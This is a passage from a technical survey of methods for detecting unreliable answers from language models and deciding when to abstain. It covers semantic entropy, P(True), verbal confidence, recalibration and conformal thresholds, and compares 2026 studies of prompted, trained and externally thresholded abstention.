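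A program can compare answers that are numbers or option letters without using a language model. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) extract the final answer from each of five samples, treat numbers such as 26 and 26.00 as equal, and compute the entropy of the results, which they call answer instability. They use the most common answer as the system's answer.

The test used 130 prompts. The AUROC was 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 79% for GPT-4o mini, 75% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 64% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o made so few errors that its figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 51% to 77%. By task type, the AUROC was 96% for following format rules but only 68% for school maths and 66% for multiple choice.

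Arana and colleagues report that answer instability performs as well as semantic entropy. But their version of semantic entropy also grouped answers by exact match, which makes the two measures nearly identical on these tasks. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well answer instability would work on free-form answers, where grouping by meaning matters most.

### How many samples are enough?

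A small sample can miss some of the answers a model might give. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 5% of the time, the chance that ten samples all miss it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that counting groups in ten samples underestimates the entropy found with 100. *SENECA* (2026) notes that no entropy estimator can avoid bias in every case.

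McCabe and colleagues reduce the bias with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. It uses the number of groups that contain only one answer. In the example with groups of 6, 3 and 1, one of the ten answers is alone in its group, so the method estimates that the sample covers 1 − 1/10 = 90% of the possibilities. Dividing the 3 observed meanings by 0.9 gives an estimate of about 3.3 meanings.

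They combined this with a second estimate of the number of meanings and used the result to correct the entropy. On biomedical questions, the correction cut Gemma 2 9B's mean squared error from 1.64 to 0.78. The estimated number of meanings by itself flagged wrong answers as well as or better than many more complicated scores, so a program that only has to rank answers may not need an accurate entropy.

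Token probabilities can reduce the number of samples needed. If the model gave its first answer a probability of 0.95, no other meaning can have a probability above 0.05, so one sample is enough to establish that the entropy is low. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) use this constraint in a statistical estimate of the entropy and keep sampling until the estimate is precise enough, so easy questions need fewer samples than hard ones. On average, their method matched the original method's AUROC with 59% of the samples, or about six instead of ten.

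Five samples may be enough for a rough filter. Five answers can split into groups in only seven ways, from complete agreement to five different answers, so answer instability has seven possible values. Arana and colleagues found that the most informative distinction was between complete agreement and any disagreement. In Wang and Zhang's tests on Qwen3 4B, more samples generally improved scores based on disagreement, but the gains for verbal confidence were irregular.

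### When every sample makes the same mistake

All of these methods treat agreement as a sign of correctness. If a model has learned a false date, it may give that date ten times out of ten. The entropy is then zero, SelfCheckGPT rates the date as fully supported, and there is only one distinct final answer. More samples don't help, because they repeat the error. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy isn't meant to catch such errors.

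Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took 15 samples for each question that a model got wrong, and called the error consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the model's main answer. They tested several scores on consistent and inconsistent errors separately, mixing each set of errors with an equal number of correct answers. The table gives each score's AUROC, averaged over four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets.

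| Score | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 88% | 46% |
| Token probability | 75% | 56% |
| P(True) | 79% | 66% |
| Probe trained on other questions | 89% | 75% |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 92% | 83% |

Semantic entropy was the best of the three untrained scores at detecting inconsistent errors but the worst at detecting consistent ones, where it did slightly worse than chance. This is expected, because consistent errors have almost no entropy, while some correct answers have a little.

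*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that token probability could in principle catch an error that a model makes consistently, because the model can repeat a wrong answer while giving it a low probability. In Tan and colleagues' tests, token probability rarely caught such errors.

Across Qwen models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion, inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, but consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, so they made up a growing share of the remaining errors. A different model can help detect consistent errors because it tends to make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong.

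Common misconceptions are an especially hard case. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often get wrong, and models learn many of the same false beliefs from human writing. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 58% for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, compared with 77% to 92% for probes. In Wang and Zhang's multiple-choice version, semantic entropy reached 69%, while asking the model once for two candidate answers and its confidence in each reached 80%.

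### Scoring a single finished answer

Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. This needs no extra pass, but the operator must be able to see the probabilities. If the provider hides them, one workaround that Wen and colleagues describe is to estimate the model's confidence from a second model's probabilities.

Multiplying the token probabilities together penalises long answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer gets 0.73 and a ten-token answer gets 0.35. Programs often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead, so that length no longer matters. Farquhar and colleagues say this works fairly well in practice but has little theoretical justification. Probabilities also fall when an answer can be worded in several ways. A model that is certain the answer is "Paris" but equally likely to phrase it in four ways gives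 each phrasing a probability of only 0.25.

Verbal confidence avoids both problems, because the model states how likely its answer is to be correct. It can do this in the same reply as the answer or in an extra pass, in response to a second prompt.

The simplest prompt asks the model for its reasoning, an answer and a confidence score. Another asks for several candidate answers with probabilities that add up to 100%, including one for "none of the above". For example, a model might give 62% to Paris, 18% to London, 5% to Berlin and 15% to none of the above. Wang and Zhang suggest that the second prompt works better because the model has to compare the alternatives and can't be highly confident in all of them.

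P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the probability that a model assigns to "True" when asked whether its proposed answer is correct. Computing it takes one extra pass that generates a single token, but requires access to token probabilities.

P(True) can also refer to a procedure that needs much more compute. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers and listed them in the prompt, along with up to 20 example questions whose proposed answers they had marked true or false. Their 70% average for P(True) therefore required as many samples as semantic entropy did, plus labelled questions.

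### How the scores compare

Wang and Zhang's comparison covers 24 methods that use only a model's text, so it leaves out token probability and P(True). The table gives the average AUROC over four models and three sets of questions with free-form answers.

| Method | One pass | Five samples |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in words, such as "I'm not very sure" | 69.8% | 79.0% |
| Confidence as a number | 72.2% | 80.8% |
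| Two candidates with a confidence for each | 74.6% | 82.0% |
| Candidates with probabilities adding up to 100% | 77.1% | 82.5% |
| Semantic entropy | – | 76.1% |
| SelfCheckGPT | – | 78.3% |

Asking the model once for probabilities over several candidate answers did slightly better than semantic entropy with five samples. Combining the two kinds of evidence did better still. For the verbal methods in the last column, the program grouped the five answers by meaning, averaged the stated confidence in each group, and chose the group with the highest average.

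SteerConf scored highest overall, at 82.6%, but its lead over the best method in the table is too small to matter. It repeats the same question with prompts that encourage more or less caution, and rates an answer as more reliable if both the answer and the stated confidence stay the same.

The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Candidate probabilities, one pass | Semantic entropy, five samples | Candidate probabilities, five samples |
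|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 76.5% | 76.9% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.0% | 77.9% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.4% | 77.9% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81.7% | 71.7% | 80.9% |

For GPT-5-mini, one well-chosen pass beat semantic entropy by 10 points, and adding four more samples did not improve the result. GPT-5-mini is the clearest example here of a model trained to reason at length before answering. Wang and Zhang suggest that it may word the same answer in more ways, making similarity between samples harder to judge. One model isn't enough to conclude that sampling works badly for reasoning models in general.

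Comparing the reasoning in different samples doesn't seem to help. COTA, a method that checks whether the steps match, averaged only 69.8% on the free-form questions. Two sound arguments can reach the same answer by different steps, and COTA counts that difference as uncertainty. For models that reason before answering, comparing only the final answers is safer.

In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 methods, including token probability and P(True), on answers given without reasoning. Their overall ranking covers four small models (1 to 4 billion parameters) on trivia, school maths and programming. Deg and EigV (which estimates the number of distinct meanings) came first. The probability of the whole answer came next, ahead of every other score that needs only one answer. For a small open model, then, whole-answer probability is a strong starting point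 that needs no extra decoding passes.

Verbal confidence and P(True) varied less from task to task but depended more on the model. Verbal confidence worked about 16% better on the Qwen3 models than on the Llama 3.2 models, and P(True) about 12% better. Both also improved by about 10% from the smaller to the larger model in each family. Farquhar and colleagues had also found that P(True) improves with size. Size isn't the only factor, since DeepSeek-V3.2 is far larger than either Qwen model in the table above but no better at stating its confidence.

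No score is best for every model and task, so an operator has to compare a few on questions like those the system will face.

### Predicting disagreement without sampling

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen et al., 2024) introduced a probe that, once trained, can estimate semantic entropy from a single answer. Training still requires sampling several answers to each question and computing their semantic entropy. The probe learns to predict that entropy from the model's hidden states, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. According to *ShED-HD* (2025), the probe predicts only whether the entropy is high or low.

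Training such a probe requires no answer key, because the labels come from the model's own samples. But when the model repeats the same wrong answer across samples, the entropy is low, so the probe learns to treat that answer as reliable. Tjandra and colleagues used the same kind of label to fine-tune a model to abstain.

A probe trained on whether answers were correct doesn't learn that mistake, but it needs an answer key and may not work well on new subjects. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, such a classifier averaged an AUROC of 69%, and did worse when the training and test questions came from different sets. Tan and colleagues' probes did much better, even on new questions, so the design of the probe and the choice of model matter a lot. All probes need access to hidden states, which rules out most commercial models.

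### Turning a score into a probability

To apply the threshold t = L/(1 + L), an operator needs the probability that an answer is correct. A semantic entropy of 0.90 nats doesn't correspond to any particular chance of error. Verbal confidence is given as a probability, but it may be badly wrong. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, Qwen3 4B answered 26% correctly, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 64 percentage points. The gap for GPT-5-mini was 12 points.

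Recalibration corrects this using questions with known answers. The program scores the model's answer to each question, records whether the answer was correct, and fits a curve from scores to observed success rates. Logistic recalibration uses an S-shaped curve,

p = 1/(1 + e^−(as + b)),

where s is the raw score and the fit chooses a and b. Isotonic recalibration allows any shape that never falls as the score rises. Where the observed success rate falls from one score to the next, it merges the two groups and gives both their average.

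Suppose a model answers 500 questions, 100 at each of five levels of stated confidence:

| Stated confidence | Correct answers out of 100 | Isotonic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 40% |
| 70% | 55 | 52.5% |
| 80% | 50 | 52.5% |
| 90% | 70 | 70% |
| 100% | 85 | 85% |

At L = 3, the threshold is 75%. With the raw numbers, the program would release the answers in the last three rows, of which 205 are correct and 95 wrong, and score 205 − 3 × 95 = −80 points. With the isotonic estimates, it would release only the answers in the last row and score 85 − 3 × 15 = +40 points. The model's answers and its stated confidence are the same in both cases.

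Logistic recalibration fits only two numbers, so it can work with fairly few labelled questions, but it assumes an S-shaped relationship between score and success rate, which may not hold. Isotonic recalibration is more flexible and needs more data. If only 20 labelled questions have scores near the threshold, the estimated success rate there could easily be off by 10 percentage points.

Neither method improves the ranking. Two answers with the same raw score get the same probability, even if one is right and the other wrong. The curve may also be wrong for questions on a different subject or after the provider updates the model. Wang and Zhang set aside 50 questions per set for such adjustments, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy for semantic entropy was still about 16 points.

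### The external threshold

When a program compares the scores with t, raising t can only remove answers from the released set, so coverage falls or stays the same. Moon found cases where a model declined a question at t = 0.75 but answered it at 0.9. This can't happen when a program applies both thresholds to the same scores, but it could if the program samples afresh each time, because the score would change. In RiskEval, applying such a threshold afterwards reduced every model's losses on very hard questions.

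A higher threshold doesn't always reduce selective risk. Suppose a program releases 100 answers and 10 are wrong. If two of the errors are among the ten answers with the highest scores, a threshold that releases only those ten raises the selective risk from 10% to 20%. Consistent errors can have this effect because they get high scores from any method based on agreement.

### Conformal abstention

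Conformal methods choose a threshold that comes with a guarantee, whereas recalibration gives only an estimate. Ou and colleagues describe a related method, ConU, which outputs a set of possible answers designed to include a correct one at a chosen rate. The same reasoning can limit how often a system releases a wrong answer.

Suppose the operator wants the chance of releasing a wrong answer to be at most 5% and has 99 questions with known answers, known as the calibration set. The program scores the model's answers to all 99, picks out the wrong ones, and finds the fifth-highest score among them. It then releases a new answer only if its score is higher than that. (If there are fewer than five wrong answers, it can release everything.)

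We can see why this works if we rank the 99 old questions and the new one together by the scores of their wrong answers, with correctly answered questions at the bottom. The system releases a wrong answer to the new question only if that question is in the top five. If the new question is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, the chance of this is at most 5%.

In general, with n calibration questions and a limit α, the threshold must satisfy

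(wrong calibration answers released + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The argument assumes that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Random draws from the same stream of questions satisfy this. The assumption fails if users start asking harder questions, or if the operator calibrates on trivia and then deploys the system in medicine. The guaranteed 5% limit is also an average over questions and possible calibration sets, so it may not hold for a particular topic or user.

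A program can meet a limit on released errors even if its score is uninformative. Suppose a model gets 30% of questions wrong and the program assigns scores at random. To keep released errors to 5% of all questions, it can release only about one answer in six, since 30% of one sixth is 5%. But 30% of the released answers are still wrong, the same rate as before.

The conformal method above limits the share of all questions that get a wrong answer. A user who sees only the released answers cares about selective risk, which is the share of those answers that are wrong. Selective risk equals the share of all questions answered wrongly divided by coverage. If 5% of all questions get a wrong answer, selective risk is 6.25% at 80% coverage but 50% at 10% coverage.

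The first limit is still useful to an operator who is penalized for each error. If at most 5% of questions get a wrong answer and L = 3, penalties lower the average score per question by at most 0.15 points. But a system that always abstains also meets the limit, so the operator has to check coverage too.

The simple ranking argument can't be used to limit selective risk, because that risk can go up as well as down when the threshold rises. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 method for selective classification, the operator instead chooses a maximum selective risk and an acceptable chance of failure, then uses the labelled questions to find a threshold that meets both. With a 5% chance of failure, about one calibration set in 20 could produce a threshold that lets through too many errors. If the score ranks answers badly, the method may find no threshold that meets the limit and still lets the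 model answer a useful number of questions.

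## Which approach does best on the same questions?

The results so far come from different models, questions and penalties, so we can't rank the approaches by comparing their scores. Four studies from 2026 tested rival approaches on the same questions. On the whole, a program that withheld low-confidence answers did better than a stated scoring rule, and about as well as trained abstention or better when the underlying answers were equally good. But the program needs calibration questions similar to those it will be used on, and two larger models did at least as well with the right prompt.

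The studies use two scales. Terven and colleagues multiply scores on the penalty scale by 1 − t, so at t = 0.85 a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. Always abstaining scores zero on both scales. At a single threshold, dividing their score by 1 − t gives the utility on the penalty scale. An average over several thresholds can't be converted this way because the divisor changes with t.

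### Training the model or training a judge

Terven and colleagues asked whether a developer should train the model that answers or a separate component that judges its answers. They tested Qwen3-14B, with its extended reasoning switched off, on 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from NQ-Open, which contains questions people typed into Google. They used test thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, equivalent to penalties of about 1.9 and 5.7.

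The simplest method was a prompt that stated the threshold and asked for a short answer or "IDK", with one example of each. Four reinforcement-learning variants trained the model on 504 questions with thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 in the prompt. They differed in three ways:

- whether training compared each reply with others in a group of four or a group of eight
- whether the model saw each question at one threshold or at all three
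- whether the reward followed the stated threshold or always used 0.75.

The other methods did not change the model's answers and only decided which to release. The calibrated filter took the model's P(True) for each answer, converted it to a probability using 500 labelled TriviaQA questions, and released the answer if that probability exceeded t. The learned selector worked the same way, except that its score came from a version of the model trained on 8,000 question-answer pairs to predict whether an answer is correct.

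The table gives scores averaged over the two thresholds, on Terven and colleagues' scale. A correct answer is worth 0.25 on average.

| Method | TriviaQA score | Coverage | Selective risk | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 |
| RL, groups of four, one threshold per question | −0.009 | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.038 |
| RL, groups of eight, one threshold per question | −0.001 | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.036 |
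| RL, groups of eight, all three thresholds | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 |
| The same, with the reward fixed at 0.75 | −0.027 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.077 |
| Raw P(True) filter | −0.075 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.229 |
| Calibrated P(True) filter | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 |

Calibration made a bigger difference than training the selector. It raised the TriviaQA score by 0.099 without changing how the filter ranked the answers, while the selector added only another 0.018. Replacing the filter with the selector raised utility from 0.14 to 0.22 at t = 0.65 and from about zero to 0.05 at t = 0.85. At the higher threshold, the filter released only 2 of its 2,000 answers, while the selector released 21% and got 11% of those wrong.

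The selector did better because its scores were better, not just because it used more labels. When Terven and colleagues used the same 8,000 labels to fit a new curve to the original P(True) scores, they did no better than the ordinary filter. The trained selector scored a correct answer above a wrong one 85% of the time, compared with 78% for P(True).

### How certain the ranking is

Terven and colleagues ran each kind of training three times with different random seeds, then estimated the uncertainty by resampling both the questions and the runs. They had planned five comparisons, so they used 99% intervals to keep the overall chance of a false positive near 5%. The selector led the calibrated filter by 0.018 (interval 0.010 to 0.026) and was ahead in all three runs.

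The comparisons between the reinforcement-learning variants were inconclusive. Making the reward follow the stated threshold gave the largest average gain, 0.036, but one of the three runs showed a decrease, and the interval ran from −0.022 to 0.084.

None of the planned comparisons were between the selector and a reinforcement-learning variant. The selector also trained on about four times as many questions as the reinforcement-learning variants did, though each of its runs took less time. The results therefore support choosing the selector on this budget, but they don't show that reinforcement learning is worse in general.

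The methods differ more clearly in a further test on 200 TriviaQA questions. Each cell gives coverage, then utility converted to the penalty scale. The reinforcement-learning column shows the variant that did best in the main test, and the table's three thresholds are the ones it trained on.

| Threshold t | Threshold in the prompt | Best RL variant | Calibrated filter | Learned selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
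| 0.60 | 78.0%, −0.08 | 29.8%, 0.10 | 46.5%, 0.20 | 45.7%, 0.27 |
| 0.75 | 78.0%, −0.60 | 30.3%, −0.03 | 23.5%, 0.08 | 33.5%, 0.19 |
| 0.90 | 75.5%, −2.50 | 26.5%, −0.37 | 0%, 0 | 10.3%, 0.09 |

Reinforcement learning taught the model to abstain much more, but not to adjust to the threshold. About three quarters of its answers were correct whatever threshold the prompt stated, so it gained points at t = 0.60 and lost them at t = 0.90. In the main test, raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered this variant's coverage by 2.0 percentage points, about the same as the 2.2-point drop for the variant whose reward did not depend on the stated threshold.

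### NQ-Open and the grading audit

On NQ-Open, every method scored lower than always abstaining would have. The selector still ranked answers fairly well, placing correct ones above wrong ones 79% of the time, but its probabilities were too high because the calibration questions came from TriviaQA. At t = 0.65, only 54% of the answers it released were correct.

Part of the problem may be the grading. Terven and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched a listed answer exactly, after minor tidying. They later reviewed 150 replies, with ChatGPT proposing labels and one person checking them. Of the 62 replies that exact matching had marked wrong, 40 were correct, 19 were wrong and 3 were unclear. All 64 replies it had marked correct were correct. They deliberately sampled certain kinds of reply, so these figures don't give the error rate for the whole test, but they show that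 exact matching can be much too strict.

Correcting the reviewed replies left the selector's lead on TriviaQA at 0.018. On NQ-Open, it raised the selector's score from −0.012 to −0.004 (95% interval −0.015 to 0.006), so the selector may be no worse than always abstaining on these questions. The unreviewed replies could contain more correct answers that the strict matching rejected. The same matching supplied the training labels, so the models may have learned to withhold some correct answers.

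### An external threshold against the "I abstain" line

Moon compared an external threshold with the best prompt from his earlier tests, which states the rule and adds the "I abstain" line. He used the same 12 versions of small open models and 500 questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA. For the external threshold, he told each model never to abstain, then released its answer only if its recalibrated P(True) exceeded t. The table gives averages on the penalty scale.

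| Threshold t | Prompt: coverage | Prompt: utility | External threshold: coverage | External threshold: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 0.05 | 46% | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 0.03 | 17% | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 8% | −0.05 | 4% | 0.01 |

At t = 0.5 the external threshold clearly did better for all 12 versions. At 0.75 the difference was too small to show which approach was better. At 0.9 the external threshold was slightly ahead, but changing the grades of about three replies per model would erase that lead. A perfect selector would have scored about 0.47 at every threshold, so there was a lot of room for improvement.

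The external threshold did better at t = 0.5 mainly because it answered more questions. When Moon compared the two methods at equal coverage, the answers with the highest P(True) were only 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than those the prompted model chose to give, a difference that could be due to chance. The prompted models chose reasonable questions to answer, but far too few for such a lenient threshold.

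The external threshold also had an advantage in these results because it was calibrated with labels from the test questions, although Moon held out each question's own label when calibrating its score. When he calibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA at t = 0.75, the program answered 29% of the questions and its utility fell to −0.26, compared with 0.02 for the prompt. At t = 0.5, its utility was also lower than the prompt's, but not clearly so.

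Calibrating on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA had the opposite effect and made the program cautious, but it still clearly beat the prompt at t = 0.5, by 0.21. A change of subject therefore hurts the external threshold by misplacing the cut-off. If an operator calibrates on easier questions than users ask, the program can do worse than the prompt, or worse than not answering at all.

### Teaching a model to apply the threshold itself

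Moon also tried to train OLMo 3 7B to apply the external threshold itself, using 2,276 TriviaQA questions with a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9 in the prompt. The target reply was the model's own answer if its recalibrated P(True) exceeded the threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise. When the prompt gave no rule or forbade abstaining, the target was always an answer.

The tuned model failed at thresholds it hadn't seen. It answered 31% of questions at t = 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1%, and its utility of 0.004 was indistinguishable from that of always abstaining. At the trained threshold of 0.9, only 3.3% of the training examples had an answer as the target, so the model may have learned mostly to decline there.

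Moon then trained a version on four thresholds instead of two. The table compares it with the original model using an external threshold, which was calibrated on labelled questions from the TriviaQA training data. The test set was 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA.

| Threshold t | Seen in training? | Tuned model: coverage | Tuned model: utility | External threshold: coverage | External threshold: utility |
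|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Yes | 64% | 0.144 | 68% | 0.173 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 27% | 0.065 | 36% | 0.112 |
| 0.6 | No | 19% | 0.048 | 27% | 0.079 |
| 0.75 | No | 5% | −0.001 | 10% | 0.036 |
| 0.9 | Yes | 0.1% | 0.001 | 1.4% | −0.016 |

This version did respond sensibly to the threshold. Its coverage fell steadily as t rose, and it made contradictory decisions on only 0.1% of questions, compared with 14.6% for the version trained on two thresholds. It failed a test Moon had set beforehand, mainly because its decisions didn't match the external threshold's closely enough, but following the rule doesn't require that match. It also trained on 50% more examples, so the improvement may not come entirely from the extra thresholds.

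A small change in the prompt's wording undid the abstention in both tuned versions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised coverage at t = 0.75 from 1% to about 94% for the first version, and from about 6% to 93% for the second. When Moon expressed the rule as points lost per error, the first version answered 32% to 42% of questions and did not abstain more often as the penalty rose. The models had learned to abstain in response to particular wording, so an operator who edits the prompt could lose most of the benefit without noticing.

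The same tuning worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. At the unseen threshold of 0.75, it raised utility from −0.054 to 0.088. This was a single training run tested on 500 questions, but it shows that the tuning doesn't fail on every model as it did on OLMo 3. One difference is that 29% of Qwen's training examples at t = 0.9 had an answer as the target, so its training data included far more cases than OLMo 3's in which answering was right under a strict threshold.

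Moon also trained both models to state their recalibrated P(True) as a verbal confidence. Two of the three OLMo 3 runs stated 29% for nearly every answer, so those values could not be used to decide which answers to release. Qwen2.5 learned to vary its stated confidence, and releasing only the answers above 75% gave a utility of 0.074.

### Better abstention or better answers?

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's answers as well as its abstention, so a comparison of final scores doesn't show which improvement mattered. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, separated the two. They trained a model to abstain, measured its coverage, and set an external threshold on the original model to give the same coverage. They could then divide the difference in selective risk into two parts:

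selective risk = r₀/c − A − D(1 − c)/c.

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything, and c is coverage. A is the net number of wrong answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a program withholds 30 answers, of which 24 were wrong. That leaves 16 errors in 70 answers, a selective risk of 23%. If training also corrects a net four of the remaining answers, the risk falls to 17%, but this further drop comes from more accurate answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain.

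Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL, the reinforcement-learning method described earlier, with several external scores for deciding when to withhold an answer. They tested three open models on three sets of factual questions. The original model would have wrongly answered 84% of the questions that TruthRL declined, 59% of those withheld using token probability, and 85% of those withheld using semantic entropy. A program using a good score, such as semantic entropy, was therefore as selective as the trained model. TruthRL still had a lower error rate because it also answered better, with a net gain of about five correct answers per hundred it gave.

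This suggests training the model only to answer correctly, then using an external threshold to decide which answers to release. Zhang and colleagues tested this combination with a probe on the model's hidden states. At the same coverage, the combination's selective risk averaged 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's and 9.4 points lower than UCPO's. UCPO is a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts how it rewards abstention during training. The lead over TruthRL was modest, with lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons.

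This recipe needs the external threshold because accuracy training alone encourages guessing. In an earlier experiment that Terven and colleagues report, Qwen3-14B scored 0.034 on TriviaQA after training that penalized errors and about −0.133 after training that rewarded only accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also found that accuracy training often made the model's own confidence signals less useful, so they had to refit the probe afterward.

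Matching coverage is a fair way to compare how well methods choose which questions to answer, but it skips a problem operators face in practice. Zhang and colleagues set the external threshold to reproduce a known coverage. An operator who starts with a penalty must work out the threshold, and that step went wrong when Moon moved from TriviaQA to PopQA.

### Combining a stated rule with a consistency check

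An operator can also use two approaches together. Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA by combining a stated scoring rule with a consistency check, which compares two answers to the same question and abstains if they disagree. At a penalty of L = 1, GPT-5 had these utilities:

| | No consistency check | Consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| No stated rule | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Stated rule | 0.18 | 0.30 |

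The stated rule alone added 0.13 and the consistency check alone added 0.23. Together they added 0.25 rather than 0.36, probably because both tend to remove the same errors. An operator who already uses the check therefore gains only 0.02 by also stating the rule, while one who already states the rule gains 0.12 by adding the check.

Higher penalties were much harder. Moon quotes the scores that Kalai and colleagues obtained with the stated rule alone at L = 3 and L = 9:

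| Model | Utility at L = 3 | Utility at L = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |

Gemini 3 Pro did best at the lower penalty and worst at the higher one. At L = 9, its utility of −1.50 means it answered at least 17% of all the questions wrongly, and even Claude Opus 4.5 must have got at least 11% wrong. So a stated rule was worth using for GPT-5 at L = 1, but at the higher penalties all four models would have done better by never answering. All four date from 2025 and have since had successors.

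Moon ran a similar test on four small models, using 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified. OLMo 3 7B scored −0.36 at L = 3 and −1.17 at L = 9, close to GPT-5's results. At L = 3, it abstained on 88% of the questions and got the other 24 wrong. The different questions and grader rule out an exact comparison, but a weak model can clearly match a strong one on utility by abstaining on most questions. After Moon's two-threshold tuning, OLMo 3 abstained on every SimpleQA Verified question at L = 3, which raised its score to 0.

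### Why the rankings differ

The next table puts the results at L = 3 on the penalty scale. Moon's figures for Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo 2 32B come from an external threshold calibrated on labels from the test questions, which probably makes the method look better than it is.

| Model and questions | Stated rule | Trained abstention | External threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA (Terven and colleagues) | −0.60 | −0.14 to −0.03 | 0.08; 0.19 with the learned selector |
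| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA and PopQA (Moon) | −0.50 | not tested | 0.24 |
| OLMo 3 7B, TriviaQA and PopQA (Moon) | −0.23 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA and PopQA (Moon) | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| OLMo 2 32B, TriviaQA and PopQA (Moon) | 0.33 | not tested | 0.30 |
| Four frontier models, SimpleQA (Kalai and colleagues) | −0.31 to −0.05 | not tested | not tested |

Two of the studies tested Qwen3-14B with an external threshold on P(True), but its utility was 0.08 in one and 0.24 in the other. Grading is a more likely cause than the source of the calibration labels, which can't explain much of the gap because Terven and colleagues also calibrated on TriviaQA before testing on it. Moon's language-model grader agreed with human-reviewed labels on 97% of a random sample of replies. Exact matching, by contrast, rejects some correct answers, which lowers both the score of any method that releases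 them and the calibrated probabilities. The questions and prompts also differed.

The source of the labels matters much more when the subject changes. The external threshold did worst on NQ-Open and PopQA, both times after calibration on TriviaQA. A rule stated in the prompt needs no labelled questions, so it avoids this weakness, but it still scored far worse than the filter on NQ-Open.

The training results depend partly on how many thresholds one model has to handle. Mohamadi and colleagues' models that did well at high penalties were each trained on only one penalty. Moon, like Terven and colleagues, wanted one model to follow whatever threshold the prompt stated, which is harder. But a fixed penalty isn't enough by itself. The variant that Terven and colleagues always rewarded at t = 0.75 had a utility of −0.14 at that threshold, the worst of the four, although its training prompts stated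 varying thresholds.

For larger models, stating the rule in the prompt sometimes matches or beats the external threshold. OLMo 2 32B scored 0.33 with the plain rule, slightly above the external threshold, and adding the "I abstain" line would have lowered its score to 0.01. OLMo 3.1 32B did best with the line, with a utility of 0.14 against 0.03 for the external threshold and −0.07 for the plain rule. The two models have the same number of parameters, so an operator can't choose the wording from size alone. The much more capable frontier models scored below zero with the plain rule, but they were tested on SimpleQA, whose questions are far more obscure.

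None of the four studies compares all three approaches on a frontier model. Kalai and colleagues used frontier models but trained none of them, while the studies that included training used open models. Commercial models have probably already had some training in abstention, so an external threshold might help them less than it helped Qwen3-14B. But GPT-5 gained 0.23 from a two-answer check, which suggests that an external threshold can still help a good deal.

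## What does each approach cost, and what access does it need?

An operator may be unable to use the best-scoring method because it requires access to parts of the model that the provider doesn't expose. With a commercial model, the operator may see only its text output. With an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, the operator can read the model's internal activity and retrain it, but has to supply the hardware and give up the strongest commercial models.

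### What each method needs

The table places each method by the least access it requires. An external threshold works with any of the scores in the last column.

| Least access needed | Prompting | Training | Decoding-time scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in and out | Stated scoring rule, I-CALM, three separate prompts | – | Verbal confidence, semantic entropy by counting, SelfCheckGPT, answer instability |
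| Token probabilities | – | – | Probability of the answer, P(True) |
| Hidden states | – | – | Probes |
| A provider's fine-tuning service | – | Relabelled examples, as in R-Tuning; penalties for errors, if the service accepts custom rewards | – |
| The weights | – | Reinforced Hesitation, TruthRL, RLCR | Learned selector |

### What the providers offer in late 2026

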